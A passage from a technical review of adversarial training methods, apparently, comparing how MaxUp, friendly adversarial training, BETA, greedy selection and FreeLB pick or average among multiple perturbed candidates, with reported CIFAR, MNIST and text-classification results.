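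These are guarantees for the worst classifier that fits the data, and ordinary training may find a better one. They also cover only linear classifiers and a class of nonlinear ones that behave regularly between neighbouring points. Later work on more general models supports a similar conclusion. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that defences based on random perturbations may need computation that grows exponentially with the dimension. In its high-dimensional experiments, training with random noise reduced accuracy more than the marginal gain in robustness seemed to justify.

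### What MaxUp achieved

Most of the 2020 experiments measure clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Gong and colleagues made the candidates with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image. They varied m for two networks, of which WideResNet-28-10 is the larger, and averaged five runs:

| m | ResNet-110, clean accuracy (%) | WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy (%) |
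|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.64 | 81.59 |
| 4 | 75.26 | 81.82 |
| 10 | 75.19 | 82.48 |
| 20 | 74.37 | 82.43 |

The standard deviations lie between 0.13 and 0.27 points. The smaller network gained 1.6 points with four candidates, but less than half as much with 20. The larger one needed ten candidates for a clear improvement. This pattern would be expected if the penalty grows with m and small networks tolerate less of it, and Gong and colleagues recommend a larger m for larger models. The theorem covers additive noise, so it explains the Cutout results only by analogy.

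The 2021 version includes a test with Gaussian noise, in which the network recognises objects from sets of points in space. Worst-of-m training raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.9% with the weakest network configuration and from 92.0% to 92.3% with the strongest.

Ni, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning*, tested the idea independently on few-shot learning, in which a model must recognise new classes from one or a few labelled images of each. They applied m random augmentations to each training task and kept the version with the highest loss. When every augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a patch from one image into another, accuracy with one labelled image per class went from 75.97% at m = 1 to 75.08% at m = 4. When they drew from a large pool of combined augmentations, it rose from 75.44% to 76.99%. The standard errors were between 0.2 and 0.4 points,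 so the rise with the mixed pool is clear, but the drop with CutMix may be chance. A mixed pool probably makes the losses vary more, which puts the highest of m losses further above the average.

One experiment in the 2020 paper measures robustness with randomised smoothing, a method that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and outputs the class that the underlying network predicts most often. If one class wins by a large enough majority, a calculation proves, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the output. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proven length is at least that radius. Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy,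 because the measure does not depend on any attack.

Gong and colleagues trained the underlying network on the worst of m noisy copies. They compared it with ordinary training on noisy images, as in the 2019 paper, and with a method by Salman and colleagues from the same year, which runs PGD during training. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
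|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 60 | 43 | 23 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| PGD with noise | 74 | 57 | 38 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| MaxUp | 74 | 57 | 40 | 31 | 22 | 15 |

Random candidates matched PGD at small radii and beat it by two or three points at larger ones, despite the calculation above. A likely reason is that a smoothed classifier has to be right on images with random noise, and MaxUp trains on the hardest of those images. Gong and colleagues likewise suspect that Gaussian candidates suit this kind of certification better than PGD does. The noise is also far longer than the radii. With σ = 0.25, one of the values they tried, its length is about 14, so the experiment falls in the range where Rajput and colleagues found random copies useful.

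Gong and colleagues tried five values of m from 5 to 150 together with four noise levels, and reported the best result at each radius, so the table does not isolate the effect of m.

Later work on smoothing used gradients again. For images that the model already classifies confidently, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) runs an adversarial search around each noise sample, because a limited number of samples can miss the rare hard ones.

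### Candidates refined by PGD

PGD brings every candidate to a high loss, so the gain from taking the worst of several depends on how much their final losses differ. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the runs ended at points far apart but with similar losses, and the loss levelled off after only a few steps. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Final losses were lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and were also tightly clustered. The spread s is therefore small for adversarially trained models, and the worst of four candidates has a loss only about one s higher than that of a single candidate.

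Mądry and colleagues concluded that restarting PGD several times per batch has no benefit in training, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch. They based this on reasoning, not on a comparison of training runs. New starts in later epochs provide variety, but they do not give the worst of several candidates for the current weights, so the argument holds only as long as the candidates have nearly equal losses.

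Even then, restarts find some additional errors. On their adversarially trained MNIST model, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 93.2% with one run and 90.4% with 20. A small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary, and only one run has to succeed. A single run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 91.8%, about half the reduction from 20 short runs, with an eighth as many gradients.

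Other attack research also suggests that random restarts use gradients inefficiently. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, a tuned PGD attack reduced accuracy to 44.51% using up to 180,000 gradients per image, while Tashiro and colleagues reduced it to 44.45% with 400 by using output-based starts. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), which combines each new gradient with earlier search directions, five runs of 100 steps and one run of 500 steps succeeded almost equally often. The method's variety comes from its update direction, and *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists the computing time saved by doing without restarts as an advantage. For a trainer with a fixed number of gradients per image, better starts or a better search may therefore help more than additional random candidates.

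### Irregular loss surfaces

The clustering of final losses is a property of particular models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied two cheap substitutes for adversarial training, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which add a penalty on the model's logits. Both distorted the loss surface and left it with many local maxima. The researchers attacked 1,000 test images per model, first with one PGD run and then with many:

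| Dataset and training method | Accuracy, one run (%) | Accuracy, many runs (%) | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 29.1 | 4.1 | 10,000 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 39.0 | 5.0 | 10,000 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 92.7 | 88.0 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 7.0 | 1.7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 7.6 | 6.7 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low partly because the budget was 16/255. On both datasets, restarts removed most of the apparent robustness of the penalty-trained models but much less of the adversarially trained models' robustness. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images and found that, for some images, the attack succeeded only from a good starting point. The bell-curve formula is misleading for such images, and the probability that at least one run succeeds is more informative. This probability is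 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for m runs that each succeed with probability p. With p = 20%, four candidates raise the chance of success to 59%. With p = 0.1%, they raise it only to 0.4%, although 10,000 restarts would almost certainly succeed. The small values of m used in training can therefore correct only mild irregularities.

### Single-step candidates

For single-step attacks, the gain depends on how curved the loss is. Suppose first that the loss is linear, so that N-FGSM's candidates differ only in their initial noise. Uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε has a standard deviation of 2ε/√3 per pixel value, so it raises the loss of the worst of m candidates by eₘ · 1.15ε‖g‖₂. The gradient step raises the loss of every candidate by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is about 44ε‖g‖₂ if the entries follow a bell curve. The worst of four candidates would therefore raise the loss by only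 about 3% more than an average one, and the worst of ten by about 4% more.

Any larger benefit has to come from curvature, which makes the gradient, and so the attack direction, depend on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Extra candidates then add little. At larger budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produced.

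Several single-step candidates could help most in the early stage of catastrophic overfitting, when the attack backfires on only a few training images. If the attack fails from one start but works from another, picking the highest-loss candidate still gives the model a useful example to train on. This protection ends once the attack fails from every start. The collapse Pan tracked took place within 100 batches, which leaves the extra candidates little time to help.

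## Rules for selecting among the candidates

After the attack, the trainer has m candidates for each input and the current model's prediction for each candidate. Researchers have proposed six main rules for using these predictions. Four keep one candidate per input, so every input still counts once in the weight update. The other two keep every candidate the model misclassifies, so the number kept varies between inputs.

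A small example shows where the rules part ways. Take one image with ten possible classes, a budget of 8/255 and four candidates:

| Candidate | Largest pixel change | Loss | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/255 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.15 | No |
| B | 7/255 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 8/255 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.35 | No |
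| D | 8/255 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.70 | Yes |

The loss is cross-entropy, so it determines the probability of the correct class (e to the power of minus the loss). The wrong-class column is an additional assumption, because the model could divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes in different ways without changing the loss.

| Rule | Keeps, if some candidate fools the model | Keeps, if none does | Kept here |
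|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | The candidate with the highest loss | The same | D |
| Smallest successful perturbation (CP) | The smallest perturbation that fools the model | The largest perturbation | B |
| Friendly adversarial training | The lowest loss among those that fool the model by a set margin | The highest loss | B |
| Best targeted attack | The largest lead of a wrong class over the correct one | The same | D |
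| Greedy selection (GS) | Every candidate that fools the model | Nothing | B and D |
| Balanced greedy selection (BG) | The same, plus the clean image if the model misclassifies it | Nothing | B and D |

The last row assumes that the model classifies the clean image correctly. No rule keeps C, although the model came close to misclassifying it.

### The highest loss

For input i, this rule keeps the candidate

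$$j^*=\arg\max_{1\le j\le m} L\big(\theta,\,x_i^{(j)},\,y_i\big).$$

Choosing the candidate with the highest loss follows directly from the min-max problem. If another candidate ends with a higher loss, this rule also drops any candidate whose attack lowered the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that training on such candidates speeds up the distortion that ends in catastrophic overfitting.

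Its weakness is that a high loss and a wrong prediction are different things. Let f be the model's logits and let v_q = f_q − f_y be the lead of a wrong class q over the correct class y. The model errs when at least one lead is positive. Cross-entropy combines all the leads:

$$L=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{q\neq y}e^{v_q}\Big).$$

Many slightly negative leads can add up to a higher loss than one positive lead. With C classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. A loss above ln C guarantees an error. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. This range widens with the number of classes, from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 4.61 for a hundred. Candidates B and C both fall within it. If candidate C had a loss of 1.3 and the remaining probability were spread evenly over the wrong classes,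 the model would still classify it correctly, yet it would rank above B.

### The smallest perturbation that fools the model

The abbreviation CP refers to the "checkpoints" that Kim and colleagues place along one attack direction. Wu and colleagues apply the same rule to separately attacked copies. If Fᵢ is the set of candidates of input i that fool the model and δᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the perturbation of candidate j, the rule is

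$$j^*=\begin{cases}\arg\min_{j\in F_i}\lVert\delta_i^{(j)}\rVert_\infty & \text{if } F_i\neq\emptyset,\\[2pt] \arg\max_{1\le j\le m}\lVert\delta_i^{(j)}\rVert_\infty & \text{if } F_i=\emptyset.\end{cases}$$

The double bars denote the largest change to any pixel value. If no candidate fools the model, the rule uses the largest perturbation, as ordinary single-step training does.

Kim and colleagues first defined the problem as finding the perturbation length with the highest loss along the line, then replaced this with finding the shortest length that causes an error. These lengths can differ because the loss may continue to rise after the first error.

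Choosing mild perturbations seems to favour clean accuracy. With three checkpoints, Kim and colleagues reached 87.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4% for PGD-7 training, which was more robust. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, their method was more accurate than PGD-2 training on clean images (49.6% versus 46.3%) but less accurate under attack (7.8% versus 10.3%). Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images attacked with PGD-7 was nearly 100%, so its low robust accuracy on test images reflects poor generalisation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that Kim and colleagues' method, unlike ordinary FGSM training, can make use of a larger training budget, but that it remained less robust than the single-step method proposed in that paper.

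The rule has a further problem in Batch-in-Batch, where almost all the candidates are the same size. PGD-10 with a step of ε/4 nearly always pushes at least one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values to the limit, so nearly every candidate has a size of exactly ε. With N-FGSM, the largest change is almost 3ε. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, it typically falls short of 3ε by about 4ε/3,072, or a hundredth of a brightness step at ε = 8/255. Choosing the smallest perturbation is therefore more or less picking a successful candidate at random. More copies still make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but they hardly improve the choice among the successful ones. This may be why Wu and colleagues found CP the least sensitive of their three rules to m, though their own explanation is that CP always keeps one candidate, whatever the value of m.

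### The mildest candidate that fools the model

Loss distinguishes between candidates of equal size. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed friendly adversarial training, which looks for the lowest loss among perturbations that fool the model with some confidence:

$$\tilde x_i=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\,L(\theta,\tilde x,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,\tilde x,y_i)-\min_{q}L(\theta,\tilde x,q)\ge\rho,$$

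where x̃ must stay within the budget and q runs over all the classes. The constraint compares the loss for the correct label with the loss for the label that the model prefers. With cross-entropy, this difference is exactly the lead of the strongest class over the correct one, so ρ sets how clearly the model must be wrong. In the example, the lead is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 for B and ln(0.70/0.135) = 1.64 for D. The rule keeps B if ρ is 0.5 and D if ρ is 1. If no perturbation fools the model, it takes the highest loss, as the standard rule does.

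Zhang and colleagues do not generate separate copies. Their candidates are the successive points on a single PGD path, and their algorithm, PGD-K-τ, stops soon after the path crosses into an error:

1. Start at the clean image and check the prediction before each step.
2. While the prediction is correct, take another PGD step, up to a maximum of K.
3. Once the prediction is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.

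Suppose K = 10, τ = 1 and the model first misclassifies the input after step 4. The algorithm takes one extra step, returns the point after step 5 and skips the remaining five gradient computations. The extra steps serve the same purpose as ρ, since each one normally raises the model's confidence in its wrong prediction. With τ = K, the method becomes ordinary PGD training.

Zhang and colleagues argue for stopping the attack early to avoid what they call cross-over mixture. A full PGD attack can push an image far past the decision boundary into the region that holds the clean images of another class, and the model then has to give different labels to points that lie close together. To show this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The classes overlapped heavily after PGD-20 but not after PGD-20-0, which stops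 as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

They also prove a bound on the adversarial risk, the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation causes an error. If the loss is at least 1 on every error, the risk is no greater than the clean loss plus the loss at a selected perturbation. Since every error counts as 1 however confident it is, the perturbation that causes the mildest error is enough for the bound, and using the one that causes the most extreme error makes the bound looser. The tighter bound is a reason to consider the rule, but it does not prove that training with the rule gives a more robust model, because the bound describes the current weights and not the effect of the next update.

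Stopping the attack too early reduces robustness. With τ = 0, the models had the highest clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose with τ until it levelled off above about τ = 2, while clean accuracy kept falling. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing τ between 0 and 3. The average number of PGD steps grew during training because a more robust model takes more steps to fool, so the candidates become harder without a preset schedule.

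The main results on CIFAR-10 combine the rule with two training objectives. The second, TRADES, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the prediction changes under attack.

| Training method | Budget in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 |
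| TRADES (penalty weight 6) | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 |

With equal training budgets, clean accuracy improved by about two points and robust accuracy barely changed. The run that gained four points of robust accuracy over standard training used twice the training budget. Zhang and colleagues took both baseline results from earlier papers, so part of each difference may come from details of the training runs.

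### One attack for each wrong class

The rules so far rank candidates that came from the same kind of attack. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, change how the attack makes them as well. Their best targeted attack (BETA) runs one attack per wrong class, each of which maximises the lead of that class over the correct one:

$$\delta_q=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big[f_q(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big],\qquad q^*=\arg\max_{q\neq y}\big[f_{q}(x+\delta_q)-f_y(x+\delta_q)\big].$$

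The model then trains on x + δ_q* with ordinary cross-entropy. The number of candidates, m, is the number of classes minus one, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. The candidates have different targets, so they differ even if they start from the same point.

Robey and colleagues object to using cross-entropy for the attack because it is an upper bound on the error. Lowering an upper bound helps the trainer, since it forces errors down. Raising one does not help the attacker, since the bound can become large while the prediction stays correct. They illustrate this with two sets of class probabilities. For ten classes and small gaps, the sets could be:

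- 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the other eight. The prediction is correct and the loss is 2.21.
- 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for one wrong class and 0 for the others. The prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.71.

Selecting the candidate with the highest cross-entropy can favour an input that the model still classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Selecting by the largest lead of any wrong class's score over the correct class's score avoids this, because that lead is negative when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong.

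Their second example shows that even a perfect search cannot fix this. A linear classifier takes two numbers (x₁, x₂) and gives the three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. For the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

Maximising cross-entropy moves the input straight up to (0, −0.2). The correct score falls to 0.2, but the other two stay at 0, so the attack fails. Moving right as well would raise the third score and lower the second equally, but this would add too little to the loss to make up for the smaller upward move. The targeted attack on the third class moves the input about 0.57 up and 0.57 to the right. The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the input is classified as the third class. The loss is 0.92 at this successful point and 0.97 at the failed one, so a rule that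 selects the candidate with the highest loss would choose the failed one.

Robey and colleagues prove that if every targeted search finds its true maximum, the selected candidate fools the model whenever any allowed perturbation can. Searches on neural networks only approximate the maximum, so the guarantee does not hold for training in practice. With two classes there is only one lead, and cross-entropy rises with it, so the two criteria always select the same candidate. Both also select D in the worked example, but if D's highest wrong-class probability were 0.20 instead of 0.70, its lead would be only 0.39, and the lead criterion would select B.

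They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested both the best weights from each run, chosen on validation data, and the last. APGD is one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack. Each cell gives the result for the best weights and then for the last, in per cent.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 | Accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
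| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

With ten steps each, BETA and PGD training were about equally robust at their best checkpoints but clearly differed by the end of training. PGD training showed robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust test accuracy after the learning rate first drops, and BETA did not. At the last checkpoint, BETA's advantage was 5.6 points under PGD-40 but only 1.5 under APGD. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the PGD-trained model oddly did better under APGD than under PGD-40, although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

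Keeping the best checkpoint can avoid most of the decline without BETA's nine attacks per image. The experiment also changes both the number of candidates and the attack's objective, so it can't show whether the other eight candidates contribute anything. That would require a run with one attack that maximises the largest lead.

As a test attack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps and one start gave robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time. This supports using the lead as the attack's objective, regardless of how useful it is in training.

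Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that trains on all the targeted candidates. It weights each candidate's loss in proportion to exp(μ × lead), where μ is a constant. Candidates with equal leads get equal weight, and a large μ approximates selecting only the candidate with the largest lead.

### Every candidate that fools the model

Greedy selection (GS), the main new rule in Batch-in-Batch, replaces the choice within each input with a filter over the whole table of candidates:

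$$K_{\mathrm{GS}}=\big\{(i,j): \text{the model misclassifies } x_i^{(j)}\big\}.$$

Wu and colleagues describe GS as early stopping for individual inputs. Ordinary early stopping ends the whole training run when robustness on validation data stops improving. GS skips an input for one training step when every attack on it has failed, on the view that further training on it is unnecessary or even harmful. Training on the input resumes as soon as an attack succeeds again.

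The filter also changes how much each input counts. The weight update averages over the kept candidates, so input i receives the share

$$w_i=\frac{|F_i|}{\sum_{k}|F_k|},$$

where |Fᵢ| is the number of its candidates that fool the model. Take three inputs with four candidates each:

| Input | Candidates that fool the model | Share under GS | Share in single-candidate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 33% |
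| 2 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 33% |

These are shares of the terms in the average, which are not quite shares of influence on the weights. Cross-entropy already gives confident correct predictions small gradients. The gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is 0.26 for candidate A and 0.86 for D. GS turns this gradual weighting into a cut-off. It also removes C, even though C's gradient of 0.59 is more than twice A's and a slightly stronger attack would probably have fooled the model.

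The reweighting does not depend on having several candidates. If attacks on input i succeed with probability pᵢ, an average of m · pᵢ of its m candidates enter the update. In a large batch, m cancels out, and the input's average share of the update is roughly pᵢ divided by the sum of these probabilities over all inputs. For example, if the attack succeeds on an input a quarter of the time, going from one copy to four raises that input's average contribution from a quarter of a candidate per update to one, but the other inputs' contributions also grow fourfold. Extra copies make the weighting steadier from step to step but leave its average nearly unchanged, so a GS run at m = 1 would already show most of the effect of reweighting.

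### The changing batch size and the loss of easy inputs

A GS update can use anywhere from zero to m · n candidates. With 128 images and m = 4, there are 512 candidates to select from. The update uses 461 of them if 90% fool the model, as can happen early in training, 256 if 50% do, and 51 if 10% do. Wu and colleagues skip the update when no candidate is left, which they say rarely happens.

Because the update averages over only the remaining candidates, it does not shrink as the model improves. At a success rate of 10%, an input with four successful candidates receives 4/51 of the update, ten times its ordinary share of 1/128. A few hard inputs can therefore have a large influence on the late stages of training. Some of them may have wrong labels or show objects that even people find ambiguous. Attacks on such inputs nearly always succeed, so GS gives them the largest possible weight at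 nearly every step. The late updates are also noisier because they average over fewer images.

Easy inputs drop out of training in the meantime, but they may still matter because they show the model what typical members of a class look like. Without them, the model can change until attacks on them succeed again. GS did not reliably improve robustness on CIFAR-100, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the loss of easy inputs. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so each discarded image is a larger share of the training data for its class. CP, which keeps one candidate per input, did better on CIFAR-100, and they suggest GS's changing and often larger batches as a second reason.

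The second reason may be more important. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only about a quarter at 8/255. If attacks succeed about as often on training images as on test images, about three in four succeed, and with m = 4, GS keeps about 384 of the 512 candidates for a batch of 128. GS would then discard fewer inputs on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, where attacks succeed less often. The two datasets could differ less late in training, because models fit their training images much better than new ones.

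### Why Wu and colleagues expect a benefit

Their explanation is that skipping correctly classified candidates makes the loss surface smoother and predictions less confident. On a smoother surface, a single gradient step can find stronger perturbations, which make better training examples. They support this explanation with three observations.

They plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 images along the gradient direction and a random direction, and found that it varied less and was closer to linear in models trained with GS or BG. They also tracked how often N-FGSM and PGD-10 fooled each model on the training images. As training went on, PGD-10 fooled the ordinary models more often than N-FGSM did, which means that a single step increasingly missed perturbations that ten steps could find. This difference did not develop in the GS models. They measured confidence as the cross-entropy between the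 model's prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes, which grows as predictions become more certain. Confidence was lower for the GS models on both training and test images.

The low confidence follows almost directly from the rule, because GS stops raising the probability of the correct class as soon as the prediction is correct, while ordinary cross-entropy training continues long after that. Low confidence may also explain part of the smoothness, because a model whose logits are closer together has a flatter loss even if its decision boundaries are the same. The comparison of success rates is better evidence because it counts errors, which don't depend on the scale of the logits. But both attacks in the comparison use the gradient of cross-entropy, and a model could resist both and still fail against other attacks.

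### Adding the clean inputs to the pool

Balanced greedy selection (BG) applies the same filter to a pool of the m · n candidates and the n clean images. Wu and colleagues intend it to preserve clean accuracy. Clean images make up 1/(m + 1) of the pool, which is half at m = 1, 20% at m = 4 and 9% at m = 10. In their experiments, BG's robust accuracy gradually approached that of GS as m grew.

BG adds a clean image only when the model misclassifies it, and attacks on such an image nearly always succeed too. If the model misclassified the clean version of input 1 in the three-input example, the counts would be 5, 1 and 0, and the shares 83%, 17% and 0%. BG therefore adds clean examples mostly for inputs that already supply most of the update's examples, and does not restore the easy inputs that GS drops. A rule that always kept one clean or attacked version of every input would restore them.

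### Hard candidates or milder ones

The min-max formulation selects the candidate with the highest loss, but Zhang and colleagues argue that such candidates can ruin training. Their method, friendly adversarial training, also selects the highest-loss candidate when none fools the model. When at least one does, it selects the misclassified candidate with the lowest loss.

The argument for selecting the worst candidate is that a robust model has to classify every allowed perturbation correctly, and correcting a mild error does not guarantee that more extreme ones are corrected. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues plotted is in the network's internal outputs, which training is supposed to change. A perturbation of 8/255 does not make a cat look like a dog to a human, so the labels are still right and a better network could separate the classes. Robey and colleagues' results also support selecting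 the worst candidate. When they lengthened each targeted attack from 5 to 20 steps, accuracy under PGD-40 rose by 5.3 points at the best checkpoint, while clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

One argument for milder candidates is that the network has limited capacity and each update changes its weights only slightly. It may be impossible to correct a distant error without damaging predictions elsewhere, whereas correcting the nearest error moves the boundary a little, so the next attack has to move the input further. The levelling-off above τ = 2 suggests that the last PGD steps add little robustness. This is consistent with the gain from longer attacks in BETA, because the shortest attack there was weak. Its five steps of 2/255 cannot cross the allowed range of 16/255.

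Which selection rule works better probably depends largely on the size of the perturbation budget. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18, standard PGD training broke down once the budget exceeded about 15/255, while friendly training remained more robust at larger budgets. Even friendly training with τ = 3 declined beyond about 23/255.

Other work argues for adjusting the difficulty to each input. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 images by the size of their loss gradient and ran single-step training on each group separately. As the step size increased, the groups with large gradients suffered catastrophic overfitting first. In *Dynamic adversarial training method based on sample robustness disparity*, Wang, Zhang and Mei (2026) argue that using one perturbation setting for all inputs ignores differences in their robustness and upsets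 the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

GS does not clearly belong to either side. Wu and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' rule as a sign that some adversarial examples are unnecessary or harmful, but GS removes the easy candidates. When every attack on an input fools the model, friendly training would use the mildest candidate once, whereas GS uses all m, including the most extreme. GS therefore gives more weight to the inputs where cross-over mixture, if it is a real obstacle, is worst.

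The comparison between CP and GS in Batch-in-Batch cannot show whether high-loss or low-loss candidates are better for training, because the two rules also weight inputs differently. A direct test would generate one set of PGD candidates for each input and use it in two training runs, one with the highest-loss and the other with the lowest-loss successful candidate from each set.

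## Training on all the candidates: averaging and combining gradients

A rule that keeps one candidate out of four discards three completed attacks. The alternative is to compute the weight gradient (the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights) at every candidate and combine the results. For one input, the combined gradient is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\,x^{(j)},\,y\big),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j=1.$$

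The plain average sets every wⱼ to 1/m, and the highest-loss rule gives one candidate a weight of 1. Other methods choose weights between these extremes or set them by comparing the candidates' gradients.

### What the plain average changes

If the m starting points are independent random draws, then for given weights the average gradient has the same expected value as the gradient at a single candidate. Averaging therefore keeps the objective of single-candidate training and makes each update less noisy, whereas training on only the highest-loss candidate changes the objective.

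Extra copies remove only part of the noise. Let V_b be the variance between different images' average gradients, and V_w the variance between candidates of the same image. For a batch of n images with m candidates each, the variance of the update is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_b+\frac{V_w}{m}\right).$$

If V_w makes up 20% of the total variance at m = 1, using four candidates per image reduces the variance by 15%, and no number of candidates can reduce it by more than 20%. Using four times as many images, with one candidate each, would reduce it by 75%.

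Hoffer and colleagues averaged over differently augmented copies of each image and found that training reached the same accuracy in fewer updates. That comparison favours extra copies, since each update then processes more images. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* controlled for this by giving all runs the same number of updates and gradient evaluations, so runs with more copies made fewer passes through the dataset. Using several copies per image still improved test accuracy. Fort and colleagues concluded that noise from sampling different images can help a model generalise, while noise from random augmentation harms it.

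Both studies measured clean accuracy with ordinary augmentation. Adversarial training might benefit too, because its gradients are noisier. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that this noise hinders the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The paper's remedy, limiting how much each example contributes to the batch gradient, improved a range of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and reduced robust overfitting, without extra candidates.

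Averaging gives less protection than the highest-loss rule when single-step attacks begin to fail. If only one of four starts produces a harmful perturbation, averaging gives that perturbation a weight of 25%, compared with 100% under the highest-loss rule.

### FreeLB: averaging along the attack path

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), developed for language models, takes its candidates from the successive steps of one PGD attack. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the attack changes the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

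A single backward pass can deliver the gradients for the input and the weights together, so FreeLB needs no extra pass for the weight update. It saves the weight gradient at each attack step and averages them at the end:

$$g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y\big).$$

With k = 3, the average covers the random start and the points after the first and second steps. The update takes three passes, compared with four for PGD-3. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as training on a virtual batch k times as large. They also keep the dropout mask (the random choice of which units to switch off) fixed during the attack, so all the gradients come from the same subnetwork.

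The candidates differ in strength, because the first is only a random perturbation and the later ones have had more gradient steps. FreeLB therefore trains on milder perturbations, on average, than PGD with the same number of steps. This may suit its original purpose of improving accuracy on unperturbed text. FreeLB raised the average score of the language model BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The larger RoBERTa-large improved from 88.5 to 88.8.

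The gains in robustness are modest. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a DeBERTa language model to classify film reviews and attacked it in four ways, three of which replace words and one of which changes characters. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Clean text | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
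|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.24 | 33.65 | 19.92 | 26.70 | 26.05 |
| FreeLB | 88.74 | 32.52 | 19.51 | 24.55 | 24.52 |

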